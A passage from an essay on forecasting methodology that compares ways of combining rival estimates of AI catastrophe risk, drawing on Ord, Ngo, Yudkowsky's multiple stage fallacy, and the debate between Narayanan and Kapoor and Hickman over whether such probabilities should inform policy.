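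| Risk if the argument is sound | First term | Second term | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (Model B) | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| 0.40 (Model A) | 0.360 | 0.030 | 0.390 |
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.030 | 0.885 |

Allowing for a possible flaw more than doubles the risk estimate for someone who accepts Model B, but hardly changes it for someone who accepts Model A. It also lowers very high estimates, as Ord and colleagues note.

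The 0.30 is hard to defend because it is supposed to be the risk if the forecaster's own argument has failed. Someone who accepts Model B could use Model A's 0.40 instead, but that turns the formula into a linear pool with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A better response is to look for a second, independent argument for Model B's estimate. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 1% of the time, and the overall risk falls from 0.048 to about 0.023.

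### Combining advice instead of beliefs

*Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (richard_ngo, 2022) argues that averaging merges rival views too early, before anyone has used them to judge what to do. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the example of someone deciding whether to apply to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On one view, the applicant will probably get in but regret going. On the other, the applicant will almost certainly be rejected but would have been happy there.

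Suppose the first view gives a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of being happy if admitted, and the second gives 10% and 90%. Both imply a 9% chance of getting in and being happy. Averaging each input first gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%, so applying looks much more promising than it does under either view. Averaging the inputs can also make an estimate too low, as it did with the risk under Models A and B.

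Ngo acknowledges that averaging the final results would avoid this, but he thinks that people more often average the inputs and that final results may not be comparable if the views involve different values. He also objects to modesty, because someone who averages their opinion with those of 99 equally trustworthy peers would almost never act on their own. If that person's estimate rose from 0.02 to 0.40, the average would rise by less than 0.004.

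Ngo proposes working out a policy from each view separately, then combining the policies. One way to picture this is a parliament where each view has a delegate, with votes in proportion to how useful its advice seems. The delegates bargain, giving up influence over decisions that matter little to them for influence over decisions that matter more. Good advice does not require precise probabilities. If Model A's risk were 0.20 instead of 0.40, its forecaster would probably still recommend alignment research.

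Splitting money between rival models can leave the average risk higher, as it does for the funder from the section on probability theory. Spending everything on alignment research lowered the average risk from 0.21 to 0.11. If the funder instead splits the money equally between that research and the campaign against misuse, and half the money achieves 70% of the full effect, the average risk falls only to about 0.14. Bargaining could avoid this extra risk, because someone who accepts Model B and thinks the danger is small might give up their half of the money in return for fewer restrictions on releasing AI models.

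Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of their dispute with the *AI 2027* team. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say common ground on policy matters more than agreement in beliefs. They also decline to give concrete scenarios for years such as 2035, because they think such scenarios make sense only within the rival worldview. A forecaster who wanted to average the two camps' scenarios for 2035 would have only one, but both camps recommend policies.

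Ngo concedes four problems:

- Some policies are hard to combine. If one view favours turning left and the other right, any choice will seem bad to someone. Ngo replies that real decisions usually offer more options, though a government deciding whether to halt the training of a particular AI system may not have many.
- People have less evidence about the quality of advice than about the accuracy of predictions, because they follow only some of the advice they get.
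- A view may deserve more influence over some people than others, for instance those with skills that matter especially on that view. Ngo suggests imagining the delegates bargaining before they know which world they are in, but leaves the details open.
- Bargaining well requires the delegates to understand one another, which is the work that the method was meant to avoid. They might also threaten each other.

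Ngo thinks compromise is still easier than merging beliefs, because people have an intuitive sense of how to compromise. *The train to crazy town* makes a related case for dividing resources among worldviews, including moral theories. It says that an ideal agent might do best by putting everything into the option with the highest expected value, but that this is too risky for ordinary people.

### Looking inside the models

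A reader of Ngo's essay replied that combining policies was the wrong direction, because it ignores how the models work even more than averaging does. The reader argued that most worldviews are local, in that each consists of a few constraints on how the world works and implies little about anything else. Two worldviews therefore conflict in only a few places, often in conditions nobody has observed yet.

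The reader gave the example of two researchers who disagree about alignment. One thinks that alignment would be easy only if two things were both true, and that they cannot both be true. The other thinks that ordinary methods will solve alignment because they solve most problems. Each line of reasoning may have worked well in many other cases. If they conflict over alignment, at least one of them does not extend to it, and the right conclusion for now may be that we don't know which. The reader thinks that forcing a resolution without finding which reasoning fails makes a person's beliefs less accurate.

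The colleague can examine Models A and B this way. Model B's rule that operators learn from failures may hold only for failures that leave a trace, because operators cannot learn from a failure they never notice. The colleague could then ask what share of dangerous failures would leave a trace, which is more useful than asking whether 0.21 is too high.

The dispute over *AI 2027* contains a similar conflict. AI Futures Project calls its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". It expects AI systems to start improving themselves and to become so capable that present calculations of what AI cannot do will no longer hold. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, in how people build and deploy them, so better technical design will not remove those limits. Both views fit much of what has happened so far, but they disagree about what happens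 after self-improvement begins.

Ngo agreed that opening up the models works better when people can do it, but thought many worldviews clash more broadly than the reader suggested. An environmentalist may know little economics and a supporter of free markets little ecology, yet each expects the details to support their own general outlook. Someone who tries to combine such views will quickly reach a contradiction that is hard to resolve, although the views may lead to largely consistent policies.

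The reader answered that limited time is no reason to leave the models unexamined, because extracting one constraint can take less work than collecting all of somebody's predictions. By the end, the two thought they might largely agree, and they still disagreed mostly about how to spend limited time. A minister who must decide tomorrow may have to compromise between policies, but a research institute with a year could look for the point where one of the rules fails.

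The colleague can admit to not knowing which rule fails and still give each model a probability of one half, bet accordingly, and keep looking for the fault. The reader's objection applies to someone who settles on 0.21 and stops looking.

### Trusting one detailed model

In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky also criticises a common way of using a detailed model, in which people list many stages an outcome must pass through and multiply their probabilities. He says this can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, after listing six stages and giving each a 50% chance. By the time Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

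Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such estimates. People may estimate the later stages without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. They may forget that an event can happen without passing through every stage. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so adding stages lowers the product. A six-stage event with an overall probability of 0.74 needs an average of about 0.95 at each stage. Someone who gives no stage more than 0.80, for fear of overconfidence, can't get an overall probability above about 0.26.

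Karnofsky has the opposite worry, that long chains make their conclusions look too likely because people leave out a necessary step or overestimate the probability of one. Either error is possible. The colleague can check for the one Karnofsky describes by asking what else would have to go right, and for the one Yudkowsky describes by asking what would explain the success of the early stages and whether that would also help the later ones.

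Yudkowsky had also used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works as an example. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier stages, and had left out alternative routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another commenter thought conditioning was harder than it sounds. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the commenter argued, cryonics might have become a large and successful industry, which would also make most of the later problems less likely.

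*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a list of separate dangers can have the opposite effect. Suppose ten independent routes to disaster each have a true probability of 1%. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 10%, but a forecaster who puts each route at 5% will get a total of about 40%. Soares's argument that survival requires many things to go right is open to the same error.

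It is therefore fair to charge people who reject averaging for one detailed model with overconfidence. Yudkowsky answers that a high probability is sometimes correct, and that a rule against stating one will also produce errors. This is true, but Trump's nomination is a single case, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate at the start might have been reasonable. The better evidence against Silver's model is that it still gave Trump only a 25% chance after he had passed four stages. A forecaster who trusts Model A could test it similarly by writing down in advance how each stage, if it happens, would change the probabilities of the later ones.

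### Declining to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use such probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they consider three ways to justify an estimate. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but there are none of human extinction by AI. The second is to use a well-tested theory. Physicists can use the record of small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones happen, but there is no such theory of AI. The third is judgement, which varies enormously from person to person. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and a quarter at 0.25% or less.

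Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that averaging helps, since forecasters may share the same biases and people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting it. They also argue that a good record on other questions can't show who is right about tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with logarithmic scoring, and about a trillion with squared-error scoring. This argument is weaker against Models A and B, because a few dozen outcomes would be enough to distinguish 0.40 from 0.02, but no outcomes exist yet.

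Their objection is partly about legitimacy. They do not mind researchers or companies using these forecasts, but they think a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a number it cannot justify to them. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the risk.

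In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that words like "negligible" are forecasts too, only vaguer. Her example is the war in Ukraine. A *Foreign Policy* article suggested in December 2021 that Russia would probably not attack, and an Al Jazeera article predicted in February 2022 that it would not invade. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before it happened. This shows that numerical forecasts can track changing evidence about a fairly unusual event, though wars have far more precedents than extinction by AI.

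Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a severe AI-enabled cyberattack, which they consider 1% likely. These figures are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total. If this person had called the risk "remote" and the attack "unlikely", nobody could have noticed the inconsistency.

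Policymakers who refuse to give a number still have to make a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs 40. The rule is worth having if the risk without it is above 5%. A government that rejects the rule on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk were lower, even if it never states an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the government still owes its citizens a justification for imposing the rule, so part of this dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the risk.

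One reader of their essay remarked that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restricting AI would increase it, and that a policy that suits a range of estimates should also do well if the risk is high.

Another reader argued that a single probability can be a poor guide to policy if it already assumes people will respond to the danger. If there is a 1% chance that a large asteroid is on course to hit the Earth, and a 95% chance that people would manage to divert it, the risk of an impact is 0.05%. A government that closed its asteroid programme because the risk was so low would raise it to 1%. Forecasters can calculate the asteroid risk without any human response, but AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a useful product. Model A's 0.40 is therefore hard to use until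 its forecaster says how much safety work they assumed.
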